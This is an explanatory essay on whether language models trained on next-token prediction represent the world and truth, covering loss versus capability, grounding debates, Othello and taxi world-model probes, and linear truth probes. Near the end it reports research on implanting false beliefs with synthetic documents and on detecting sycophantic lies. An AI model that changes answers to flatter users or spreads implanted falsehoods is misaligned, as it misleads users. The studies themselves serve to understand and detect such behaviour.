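In late 2026, the two leading American developers argued in public about how much can be learned from a model's loss. Pachocki based his case for perplexity on compression, describing modern AI methods as mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a compressor. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models on the company's test set was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. From the first model to the last, the typical probability assigned to the correct next token rose from about 37 percent to about 47 percent. The test set was the same for every model, so its entropy did not change and the entire improvement was a fall in divergence.

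The mathematical results are the most striking support for Sutskever's side. The models produced proofs that nobody had written before, so they must have learned more than the sentences in their training text. But the models also went through post-training, so next-token prediction alone may not have produced the proofs.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, focused his reply on post-training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the reward-based part of post-training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports his comparison of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1. Both have a loss of about 0.904, yet they score 127 and 142.5 respectively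 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. GPT-4.5 scores lower than o3 (137 against 149) despite its lower loss (0.876 against 0.902), according to the table in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov estimated the size of this effect for models with public weights. He compared reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity, and found that their scores on a general capability index rose over time about half as fast as those of the best open models (95 percent interval, 35 to 75 percent). The result was similar whether he measured perplexity on code, web text or other data. He is unsure whether it holds for the leading closed models.

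Loss can also fall faster without a matching change in measured capability. Cotra and Denain calculated for the evaluation group METR that OpenAI's loss has fallen much faster since early 2026. *gw's Shortform* (2026) attributes this to OpenAI catching up after failing for two years to scale up pretraining. METR found no matching break in the trend of two capability indexes, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as long chains of reasoning, and that using it well can raise benchmark scores when loss hardly changes.

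None of these figures measures factual accuracy. OpenAI's test set is its own code, so results on it are almost no evidence of whether a model gets facts such as birthdays or capitals right. The capability indexes combine many benchmarks, so a model could improve on them through better programming while inventing as many biographies as before. The exchange does show that two assistants built on equally good predictors can differ widely in ability, and Kaplan lists honesty among the things reinforcement learning teaches. To show how prediction relates to truth, a developer would have to publish factual accuracy, abstention and loss for the same series of models, before and after post-training.

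### Errors that compound

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and a prominent critic of language models, attributes the problem to how models generate text. If each token has a probability e of being wrong, a text of n tokens is entirely right with probability (1 − e)^n. If e is 1 percent, that probability is about 13 percent for 200 tokens and about 0.004 percent for 1,000.

According to *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024), the formula holds when the prompt has a single correct response and, at every step, the model has about the same chance e of missing the next token of that response, given that everything before it was right. Multiplying the probabilities then gives the chance of reproducing one particular text exactly, but most questions have many correct answers. A model that writes "Paris" where the reference text has "the city of Paris" departs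 from that text without saying anything false.

People who apply the formula to truth in general also assume that errors occur independently at each token. A model that either knows a subject or doesn't might get every token right in 99 percent of its answers and every token wrong in the rest. Its average error per token would also be 1 percent, but 99 percent of its 200-token answers would be flawless. The risk also varies within an answer. If only 10 of the 200 tokens state facts and the others are safe, a 1 percent risk on each of the 10 leaves about a 90 percent chance that everything is right. Longer answers offer more opportunities for error, but the number of separate claims matters more than the number of tokens.

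The formula also assumes that errors are never corrected. A model can't delete a wrong token, as the Llama model's answer about the Oder showed, but it can write a correction. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that software around a model can also check each step, go back and try another.

The mathematical results of 2026 are the strongest evidence against compounding as a practical limit. A proof can run to 10,000 tokens, and one bad step can ruin it. At an error rate of 1 percent per token, the chance of finishing without a mistake would be about 2 in 10^44. A model that never corrected itself would need an error rate below 7 in 100,000 to succeed even half the time. Either errors have become extremely rare or the systems find and discard most of them. In both cases, (1 − e)^n with a fixed e is a poor guide to what the systems can do.

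Compounding errors cannot explain the falsehoods in TruthfulQA. The model answered "seven years of bad luck" because those words were likely, and the answer is too short for an earlier mistake to have caused it.

Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that teacher forcing can prevent a model from learning to predict the next token well in the first place. Teacher forcing is a training method in which the model always sees the correct text so far, whereas during generation it continues from its own earlier tokens. They think the compounding argument leaves out this deeper problem by starting from an accurate next-token predictor that then goes wrong during generation.

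Bachmann and Nagarajan's example is a puzzle in which several paths lead out from a central start. The prompt lists all the links and names the start and a goal at the end of one path, and the model has to write out the path between them. During training, the model is given the correct path so far, so from the second step on it only needs to look up the one link that continues it. They call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its trainer. The shortcut doesn't work for the first step, because several links leave the start and the model has to work out which one leads to the goal. Since the model can fit all the later steps without looking ahead, it gets little training signal for learning to look ahead.

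Two versions of GPT-2 and a model with a different architecture, Mamba, did no better on this puzzle than picking a path at random, even with only two paths of length five, according to the summary in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024). A model that has learned only the shortcut guesses the first step and then follows that path without error, often to the wrong end, so its output can be coherent but false. A low average loss can hide this failure. If a model has to predict five steps and only the first is a coin toss, its average loss is only about 0.14 nats per step, but half of its answers are wrong.

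The result supports the continuation view less than it might seem to. The same path has no hard step when it is written backwards from the goal, because only one link leads into each point. The difficulty therefore comes from the order in which the answer appears in the text. Training the model to predict several tokens at once avoided the failure in some settings, but not consistently, and *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task* treats the teacher-forcing explanation as a hypothesis. The failure also concerns tasks that require planning ahead, whereas completing "The capital of France is" only requires the model to have learned the fact.

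## Grounding: whether representations learned from text refer to the world

On the continuation view, a model's representations connect words only with other words. A model that names Paris as the capital of France would have learned how people use the word "Paris" but nothing about the city.

Much of the disagreement about grounding comes from treating three relations as one. A representation can refer to a thing, meaning it is about that thing. It can have a structure that matches the thing, as a street map does. And its owner can have sensory contact with the thing. Each relation can occur without the others. Someone who has just come across the name of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano can ask who he was, and the question is about Peano even though the asker has never met him and knows nothing about his life. A map in a fantasy novel might happen to match the streets of a real town, but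 it isn't a map of that town if the artist had never heard of it. A newborn in Paris sees the city every day without a word for it or any idea of its layout.

### The dictionary and the octopus

In 1990, when many AI programs applied explicit rules to symbols, the psychologist Stevan Harnad asked in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* how such symbols could mean anything to the system itself. The rules operate only on the symbols' shapes, and people supply the interpretation. He compared the problem to learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where each entry explains one unfamiliar string with others, so the learner never reaches a meaning. Harnad thought this was difficult but not hopeless for someone who already has a language, since cryptologists decipher ancient scripts by drawing on their own language and their knowledge of the world, but impossible for someone learning a first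 language.

Harnad's solution was to connect the basic symbols to the senses. A person stores something like a copy of the image a horse projects onto the retina, which lets them compare one horse with another. They also learn which features distinguish horses from mules and donkeys, which lets them name horses. Once some names are connected to the senses in this way, a person can learn others from descriptions. For example, anyone who can recognize horses and stripes can learn from a sentence what a zebra is.

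Harnad's argument is weaker against transformers than people often assume. He was criticizing rule-based programs, and he hoped that neural networks would connect names to the senses. He also denied that sensory contact is enough for meaning, because a stored image of a horse doesn't mean "horse" any more than a photograph in a camera does. His *Language Writ Large* (2024), which includes an exchange with GPT-4, still distinguishes direct grounding through the senses from indirect grounding through words.

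Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, apply the grounding problem to language models. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, the things outside language that a speaker wants to get across. In their thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on separate islands exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict how one of them replies to the other. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering in that person's place.

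The octopus handles small talk well. When the other islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus does not know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!", which has followed similar messages before. When a bear attacks the islander, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus cannot help.

The story combines a claim about meaning with a prediction that a system trained only on text will be useless in such an emergency. The prediction looked reasonable at the time, when GPT-2 answered Bender and Koller's bear problem with "You're not going to get away with this!" It has held up poorly since. Coelho Mollo and Millière noted in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that language models often gave plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult. Bender and Koller had argued that the octopus would have to memorize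 an unlimited number of replies, but that would be true only if it could not generalize.

Bender and Koller's claim about meaning is that the octopus could not pick out a coconut from a row of objects. A model without images can't do this either. Whether such a model can say true things about coconuts is a separate question. Bender and Koller warn against confusing what a speaker intends with the facts, because speakers make mistakes and tell lies. A learner who recovered the intent behind every sentence on the internet would still have to work out which writers were right.

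### A theorem about assertions

Bender and Koller also imagined a model that has read all the Java code on GitHub and then has to run a program. They thought that code alone contains no information about how to execute it, but conceded that programmers' tests contain some. A unit test might assert that a function returns 4 when given 2 and 2. Programmers mostly write assertions that hold, so a large body of code contains many hints about what its expressions evaluate to. Prose may contain similar but weaker hints, because people tend to assert what they believe.

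Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, asked how far such hints could take a learner with unlimited data. They gave an idealized learner access to an oracle that answers any question of this form:

A(e, e′ | c) = 1 if the expressions e and e′ have the same value in context c, and 0 otherwise

The learner can query the oracle any finite number of times while it builds a representation of each expression. A second program, which has no access to the oracle, then receives two representations and a context and must decide whether the expressions have the same value in that context. The learner succeeds only if this program is right every time.

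The learner can succeed when every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, a property that Merrill and colleagues call strong transparency. It goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, until the oracle confirms that one equals the expression. It then stores that string's position in the list. In a language of simple sums, "2+6" and "4+4" both lead to the string "8", so they get the same number. Two sums get the same number exactly when they are equal, but nothing connects these numbers to quantities of actual things.

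The learner can fail when an expression's value depends on context. Merrill and colleagues construct a family of languages in which a function checks whether n is less than M. Each program shows n, but M is hidden and may be infinite. The learner has to represent the function call and the word "True" so that a second program can tell, for any n, whether they agree.

Suppose M is infinite and the learner asks about values of n up to 5,000. The oracle answers each time that the two agree. It would have given the same answers if M had been 5,001, so the learner would have built the same representations. But when n is 6,000, the function returns True if M is infinite and False if M is 5,001. The second program therefore must be wrong in one of the two cases. If the learner asks about larger values, the same problem arises with a larger finite M.

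The result depends heavily on its assumptions. The definition of success allows no errors, and the value of an expression depends only on the surrounding text, not on the state of the world. Merrill and colleagues say they prove nothing about natural language, although they expect it to be harder than their examples. They also note that if n has an upper limit, the learner can find what it needs by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 questions for a limit of a million.

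The theorem also gives little reason to think that contact with the world would help. A learner who could run the programs would see True or False for one value of n at a time, which the oracle already reveals. No finite number of runs can distinguish an infinite M from a very large one. Finite evidence fits infinitely many hypotheses, and people who learn from the world face the same problem.

### Can words refer without experience?

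*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey of natural language processing researchers, about half of whom agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. Proponents of this view have disputed different premises of the octopus argument.

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) reject the premise that meaning depends on reference. People understand "aphid-sized accordion" although none exist. They also understand "postage stamp" without having considered everything it could apply to, such as stamps made of clear glass or stamps too small to see. Roughly, something is a postage stamp if you pay for it and attach it to a letter so that someone will deliver the letter. Piantadosi and Hill call this kind of relation to other concepts a conceptual role, and a model that has learned that stamps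 go on letters has learned part of the conceptual role of "postage stamp".

They argue that text reveals these roles because people who had the concepts wrote the text, much as the moon's motion reveals gravity because gravity causes the motion. They compare this to AlphaFold, a protein-folding network that often arranges the parts of a protein correctly around a zinc ion, even though its input never included one. If they are right, nobody can establish what a model's words mean from its architecture, training data or loss function. Researchers have to examine how its hidden states relate to each other. Ackermann and Emanuilov do not do this when they infer from the transformer's design that it holds only a "pseudo-ontology".

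However, conceptual roles alone don't determine what concepts refer to. Coelho Mollo and Millière object that indefinitely many networks of concepts are consistent, so something else has to pick out the one that fits our world. This hardly matters for "prime number", but the truth of "Paris is the capital of France" depends on a particular city. Piantadosi and Hill don't deny this, and treat reference as one part of meaning that some concepts have and others lack.

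Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, accept that meaning requires reference but deny that reference requires experience. They imagine ants whose trails in the sand happen to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a logic student, Luke, who texts the same words. Gödel, not Peano, proved this, so Luke's message is false. The ants' trails are neither true nor false because they aren't about anyone.

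Luke may have learned the name "Peano" from a single mistaken sentence. His only substantial belief about Peano would then be false, and the description he associates with the name would fit Gödel. His word still refers to Peano because it belongs to a practice of using the name that goes back to Peano himself. Mandelkern and Linzen take this account from the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam. In one of Putnam's examples, a speaker who can't tell elms from beeches points at an elm and calls it a beech. The statement is false, which shows that the speaker's word "beech" means beeches, even though the speaker relies on other people to know the difference.

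The words in a language model's training text also have this kind of history. The word "Peano" reaches the model through writers whose use of it goes back to Peano, whether or not the model can trace that history. The claim that the model receives only bare forms omits this history. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model belongs to the community of speakers, and whether referring requires an implicit intention to use words as that community does, as small children seem to have.

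On this account, words refer easily, but that does not make a source reliable. Luke, for example, uses a word that refers in a sentence that is false. The account usefully distinguishes two kinds of hallucination. A made-up birthday for a real mathematician is a false statement about that person, whereas a biography of a scholar the model invented is about nobody, because the name has no history that leads back to anyone.

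### Vector grounding

Coelho Mollo and Millière set a higher standard by asking whether a model's hidden states, and not just the words it outputs, can be about the world without a human to interpret them. They call this the vector grounding problem because hidden states are vectors (lists of numbers) rather than symbols.

"The Vector Grounding Problem" distinguishes five things that researchers call grounding: reference, links to sensory or motor representations, links to other words, agreement between speakers about what they mean, and links to a store of knowledge such as a database. It argues that only reference can solve the problem, because the other four connect representations with more representations and leave open how any of them came to be about anything.

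To show that even sensory data may not give a model direct access to the world, Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an implant that records everything millions of people see, hear and do over their lives. A model is then trained to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. It would have far richer data than a language model, and probably more information about the world, but it would still have only recordings of other people's contact with things. If a language model's lack of direct access rules out reference, this model's does too. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that adding images or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model's representations to refer to the world.

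The peer-reviewed version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), gives two conditions for a hidden state to refer to something:

1. It carries information about that thing through some causal chain, which may be long and indirect.
2. A process of selection, such as evolution or training, has given it the function of carrying that information.

Smoke carries information about fire, but it doesn't represent fire, because nothing selected it to carry that information. Certain neurons in the visual system do represent edges, because evolution selected them for responding to edges. Smoke can't misrepresent fire, but selection makes error possible for these neurons, since one that fires when no edge is present has failed at its function.

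Language models meet the first condition because people who live in the world wrote their training text. In their summary of *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière base their case for the second condition mainly on post-training. If developers reward a model for accurate answers, training preserves hidden states that carry information about the facts because those states help the model answer accurately. Their case for prediction alone is more tentative, and they consider it most plausible in tightly constrained domains such as board games.

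The argument from post-training is weaker where human raters judge the answers, because training then selects hidden states that track what the raters believe, including their misconceptions. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that reference is the kind of grounding that matters but maintains that the problem is still unsolved.

### A board that no one showed the model

Several experiments have looked directly for structure in hidden states. The best known uses Othello, a game in which two players place discs on a board of 64 squares and flip the opponent's discs by trapping them in a line. *Emergent World Representations*, a 2022 paper by Kenneth Li and colleagues, describes a small transformer trained on 20 million Othello games. A program generated the games by picking legal moves at random. The model received only the names of the squares played, such as "E3",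 with no rules and no indication that a board existed.

After training, the model's most probable next move was illegal only about 0.01 percent of the time. When the researchers removed every game with one particular opening from the training data and tested the model on games with that opening, the error rate was still only about 0.02 percent, so the model had not memorized the games.

They then trained probes to read the state of each square from the model's hidden states. Small neural network probes were wrong about 1.7 percent of the time, and linear probes more than 20 percent. This left it unclear whether the model itself represented the board, because a neural network probe might compute the board from a list of moves that the model had merely stored.

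The researchers therefore changed the hidden states so that the probe read one disc as the opposite colour, and let the model continue. The model's predictions changed to the moves that would be legal on the altered board, even when no legal game could produce that board. Its set of predicted moves contained about 0.1 errors on average, compared with about 2.7 without the intervention. The model therefore used the encoded board in choosing its moves.

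In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues explained why the linear probes had failed. Li and colleagues had trained them to classify discs as black or white, but the model encodes whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. Linear probes trained on that distinction were more than 99 percent accurate in the middle layers, and adding a vector to the hidden state was enough to flip a disc in the model's representation of the board.

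These results contradict the claim that next-token prediction can produce only associations between tokens. The model represents the changing state of the board, which the text never describes, and not just which moves often occur in the same games. But Othello is an unusually favourable case. The rules fully determine which moves are legal, every game in the data obeys them, and the model was trained on 20 million games played on a board of 64 squares. Text about the real world, by contrast, is incomplete, and much of it is wrong.

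### Places and dates

Evidence from ordinary language is less clear-cut. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a 2021 study by Liétard and colleagues, who tried to predict the GPS coordinates of cities and countries from the representations of several language models. The predictions were better than chance for every model, and better for larger models than for smaller ones. In a 2022 study, Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 a few examples of colour words paired with the numbers computers use for those colours. It then gave reasonable numbers for colour words not in the examples, which suggests that it had already learned from text how the colours relate to each other.

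Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark ran a much larger test in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023). They gave Llama 2 base models the names of nearly 40,000 places around the world and recorded the hidden state at the last token of each name. They trained a linear probe to predict latitude and longitude from the hidden states for some of the names, then tested it on the rest. They did the same for time, using the death years of more than 37,000 historical figures, the release dates of songs, films and books, and the dates of news headlines.

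They measured success with R², which compares the probe's errors with those of always guessing the average:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

A probe that always guesses the average scores 0, and one that predicts perfectly scores 1. On the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, the probe scored about 0.91 for places around the world and about 0.84 for years of death. It did much worse at locating places within New York City. The probe also scored higher on larger models.

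A probe can use clues that fall short of knowledge. A name that sounds Polish suggests a location in Poland, and "Ethelred" suggests the early Middle Ages. The researchers tested for this by leaving entire countries or centuries out of the probe's training. Its predictions for those countries and centuries became clearly worse but remained better than random. So part of the original score probably came from recognizing groups of names, but the hidden states also place those groups in roughly the right order.

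Ackermann and Emanuilov describe semantic space as "flat", with no structure for time. The result for dates shows that this is wrong as a claim about hidden states. A direction in those states corresponds to historical time, and a linear probe can use it to order people by when they lived. Aristotle died nearly 1,900 years before Galileo was born, so the probe would order them correctly even if it were off by several centuries for each.

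The probes do not rule out a weaker version of the claim, because they do not show that the model uses this information whenever it matters, for instance when a prompt says that one thinker taught the other. Researchers could test this by altering the model's hidden state, as Li and colleagues did with the Othello discs. They could shift the hidden state for one thinker along the time direction, by a few centuries or by two thousand years, and see whether the model becomes more or less likely to accept that he taught the other. If the shift made no difference, the model would represent chronology but not use it in that context.

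### Good predictions from a bad map

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) provides the strongest evidence against inferring too much from accurate predictions. Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. Given a start and a destination, the models nearly always proposed legal turns and usually produced valid routes, which would count as having learned the city by the standard of the first Othello test.

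The researchers then reconstructed a street map from the models' routes. It contained streets that do not exist, some of which would have had to pass over others. When the researchers forced a detour at 1 percent of turns, the share of valid routes from models trained on efficient routes fell from nearly all to about two thirds. A model trained on random walks through the city handled detours much better, probably because random walks cover more of the streets and more of the possible turns from each one.

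Vafa and colleagues extended the idea to physics in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a transformer on simulated orbits of planets, and it learned to predict the orbits accurately. If it had also learned Newton's law of gravitation, it should have been easy to train further to predict the forces on the planets. But the law that best fitted the forces it predicted made no physical sense and changed from one sample of solar systems to another. The model had apparently learned rules of thumb that work for orbits.

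These findings conflict with the Othello result less than they appear to, because training favors whatever structure helps predict the training data. In random Othello games, knowing the whole board helps at every move. On efficient taxi routes, a driver rarely needs to know what happens after a wrong turn. A model can also predict an orbit from its earlier path without calculating a force, just as Kepler described how the planets move decades before Newton explained why.

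The taxi models suggest that a model may answer common factual questions about a subject correctly and still have a confused picture of it. A benchmark of common questions would not reveal the confusion, which shows only when someone asks an unusual question. Someone who relies on a model for directions, for example, would need to know how it handles a closed street.

### Whether a map is enough

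A structure that matches the world makes a model more useful, but the match alone does not make the model's states refer to the world. A program generated the Othello model's 20 million games, so there were no physical discs or board for its hidden states to be about. The same states would fit a wooden board, a screen or any other system that follows the rules. If they represent anything in particular, it must be because of how they came about, for example because training selected them for tracking the state of the program that produced the moves. This explanation would follow from Coelho Mollo and Millière's conditions.

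A language model has both ingredients to some degree. The structure of its hidden states roughly matches the positions of cities, and it comes from the writing of people who visited or measured those cities. On an account like Mandelkern and Linzen's or Coelho Mollo and Millière's, this makes a reasonable case that "Paris" and the states behind it are about Paris. It won't convince anyone who thinks that reference requires a body or a life among other speakers.

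A model's usefulness depends more on the accuracy of its map than on whether its representations refer to the world. If the map puts Lyon in the wrong place, the model will give bad directions whether or not its "Lyon" refers to the city.

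## Truth: whether models represent true and false statements differently

A model's hidden states might correctly encode where Paris and Lyon are without marking "Lyon is the capital of France" as false. Ackermann and Emanuilov would expect this, since they hold that nothing in next-token training allows a transformer to track truth. Researchers have tested the idea by looking for a consistent difference between a model's hidden states for true and false statements.

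### How a truth probe works

The researchers collect statements labelled true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France." They run each one through the model and record the hidden state at one layer, usually at the final full stop, where attention can draw on the whole sentence. Each statement becomes a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in the main model studied by Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. Their linear probe then computes:

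P(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Here h is the statement's hidden state and μ is the average hidden state over the training statements. The dot means multiplying each number in h − μ by the matching weight in w and adding the results. A total of 2 gives a probability of 0.88, and a total of −2 gives 0.12. Fitting the probe means choosing the weights that make the labels most probable. The hidden states with a probability of 0.5 form a flat boundary, and w points at right angles to it, toward the true side, so researchers call w a truth direction. A simpler way to find a truth direction is to subtract the average hidden state of the false statements from that of the true ones. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) found this method reasonably accurate, but less accurate than fitting the weights.

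A probe's good fit to its training statements shows very little. Poulis and colleagues trained on 1,116 statements about cities, and with 4,096 dimensions a flat boundary can separate that many points under almost any labelling, even a random one. The probe therefore has to work on new statements, preferably about new topics. The usual score is the AUC, the chance that the probe gives a random true statement a higher probability than a random false one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a score near 0 means the probe usually ranks false statements above true ones.

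To test whether the model uses the truth direction the probe found, researchers add a multiple of it to the hidden states while the model runs, an intervention similar to those in the Othello experiments. If the model uses this direction, true continuations should become more probable.

### The early probes

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained small neural networks to classify statements on six topics, including cities and animals, as true or false from a model's hidden states. The method doesn't fully support the title, because a probe that recognizes false statements shows how a model encodes them but not whether the model would produce one to deceive.

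Collin Burns and colleagues looked for a truth direction without using true/false labels. They paired each statement with its negation and searched for a direction along which the two probabilities add up to about one and neither is close to one half. Features other than truth also fit that description. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) describes a proof that arbitrary probes can meet the criterion equally well, and experiments in which the method failed because truth was not the most prominent difference between the statements.

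In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark went back to using labels, training linear probes on simple, unambiguous statements marked true or false. They chose hidden states that influenced the model's output, and found that a direction learned on one topic also separated true from false statements on other topics and in other sentence structures. This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that a transformer cannot represent truth, but it does not explain why next-token training would produce such a direction.

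### Why predicting text can favour a truth direction

In October 2025, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues proposed an answer in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. They suggest that true statements tend to occur together, as do false ones. For example, a page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat. A model that detects the first falsehood can therefore better predict the second.

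They tested this in an artificial world where every training text has four tokens: a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute. An example is "capital of France", "Paris", "Churchill's nationality", "British", with each phrase treated as one token. With probability ρ, both attributes are correct. Otherwise, a program draws both at random. The false texts have no distinctive style, so a model can recognize them only by comparing the first attribute with the one it has memorized.

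In the main experiment, there were 512 attributes and ρ was 0.99. Suppose a model ignores the first pair. Its best prediction gives the memorized second attribute a probability of about 0.99 and divides the remaining 0.01 among the others. On a false text, the second attribute is nearly always one of those others, so the loss is about ln(512 / 0.01), or 10.8 nats. A model that has detected the false first pair can spread its probability evenly, for a loss of ln 512, or 6.2 nats. On a true text, detecting that the first pair is true saves only 0.01 nats. The average saving is 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 4.6, or about 0.056 nats. As the number of attributes grows, the saving approaches:

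H(ρ) = −ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ)

The saving is largest, at 0.69 nats, when half the texts are false. The model can therefore lower its loss by registering whether a statement is true. This works only because false statements cluster in the same texts. If the program corrupted each attribute independently, the first pair would carry no information about the second, and the saving would be zero.

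Ravfogel and colleagues also worked out how a one-layer transformer can do this. At the first attribute, attention adds a contribution from the subject to one from the attribute. Training shapes these contributions so that they largely cancel if the attribute is the memorized one and leave a remainder if it isn't. The hidden state is therefore a longer vector after a false pair. In the simplest case, its squared length is 2 after a true pair and 2 + 2α² + 2β² after a false one, where α and β are the strengths of the learned contributions. Layer normalization, a standard step in transformers, then rescales every hidden state to the same length. This shrinks the longer vectors more, so any component that all the hidden states share ends up smaller after a false pair, and a linear probe can separate the two cases by that component alone. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that no linear boundary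 exists in this model without normalization. The rescaling also spreads the predicted probabilities for the second attribute more evenly after a false pair, which lowers the loss.

When the embeddings and attention were also trained, the model learned in two stages. Within about 1,000 batches it had memorized the facts, and it gave the memorized second attribute a probability near 1 even when the first pair was false. The truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples, and the model's confidence on false texts began to fall at about the same time. A higher share of true texts delayed the second stage. It still occurred when 99.9 percent of the texts were true, but not when all of them were. Small transformers trained on pairs of ordinary English sentences went through the same two stages. Each model saw only one kind of fact, such as where people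 worked, so the experiment did not test whether a direction learned for one kind of fact would work for another.

The evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weaker. Ravfogel and colleagues used 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled about 2 percent of the events as certainly false. Two events from the same article were both labelled false about twice as often as chance would predict. But these labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened. If an article accurately reports that "the rebels did not surrender", the surrender is still labelled false, so the count shows that denials cluster rather than false claims. The hypothesis is plausible anyway, since some writers and websites are much less careful than others.

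Ravfogel and colleagues then looked for the same behaviour in Llama 3 8B, using statements about which languages people speak. A linear probe separated true statements from false ones with more than 95 percent accuracy in the middle and late layers. The correct answer to a new item was about 4.5 times less probable after two false statements than after true ones. Adding the truth direction to the hidden states tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false statements.

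They also examined saved copies of Pythia-6.9B, a base model, from different points in its training. Between step 1,000 and step 143,000, the share of facts it completed correctly rose from under 1 percent to 87.5 percent. The AUC of a probe that predicted whether the preceding statements were true rose from 0.47 to 0.83. The two measures rose together for much of training, so the stages were less distinct than in the artificial world. Normalization also did not appear to create the separation. The incentive may well be the same in large models, but the mechanism is probably different.

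### Truth or word association

Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that Azaria and Mitchell's probes failed on negated versions of their training statements. A probe that tracks truth should classify "The city of Paris is not in Australia" as true.

Poulis and colleagues traced this failure to layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, where a probe trained on plain statements about cities had an AUC near 0 on negated ones, so it got them almost exactly backwards. We would expect this if those layers record that "Paris" goes with "France" and not with "Australia", regardless of the rest of the sentence. This closely fits Ackermann and Emanuilov's description of embeddings. In the middle layers, however, the same kind of probe classified both plain and negated statements correctly. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*,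 trained new probes on negated statements and found that they separated true from false as well as before. The failure that Levinstein and Herrmann found was therefore probably in the probe, not in the hidden states.

Arithmetic gives further evidence against word association as the explanation. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on calculations with one operation, such as "37 + 15 = 52", and tested it on statements about cities. The probe had an average AUC of 0.96 at layer 25, although the two kinds of statement share hardly any words.

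However, the direction does not carry over to every kind of statement. A probe trained on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille" scored only 0.57 on lists of five cities. A probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82, so the hidden states did contain the information, but along a different direction. Probes also transferred poorly from simple sums to longer ones.

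In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that models have both general and specialized truth directions. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth worked on the other four. But they scored only about 0.55 at detecting sycophantic lies, where the model had changed its answer to agree with a user. A probe trained on all five kinds plus the sycophantic lies did well on each. In steering tests on a smaller model, most specialized directions slightly strengthened its preference for correct answers, while the general direction slightly weakened it. So a direction can help detect falsehoods without being the one that controls what the model writes.

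One of the five kinds was truth in fiction, where "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" counted as true. A direction that groups this sentence with a true statement about the boiling point of water cannot represent agreement with the real world alone. It seems to represent whether a statement is correct by the standards of the texts it belongs to.

### Truth or common assertion

Most true statements in these datasets are also statements that people often write, so a probe might detect what people commonly assert rather than whether a statement is true. Experiments in the artificial world of Ravfogel and colleagues cannot distinguish these two possibilities, because the "true" attribute there is the one that usually follows the subject.

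In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) separated the truth of a claim from what a model had read about it. They trained a Llama model on 40,000 synthetic documents consistent with a false claim, for example that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. For most claims, probes trained on general knowledge then classified the new falsehood as true and the fact it replaced as false, even though only the documents had changed. Claims that contradicted basic science, such as a different law of gravity, were harder to instill, perhaps because they conflicted with so much else that the model had learned.

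Slocum and colleagues also ran a stricter test on a smaller model. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims, added 20 facts they had not implanted, and searched for a direction that separated true from false across all of them. They included the implanted truths to detect probes that merely recognized synthetic documents. The resulting probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, which concerned recent events. However, the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and the probes may have relied on traces of this difference.

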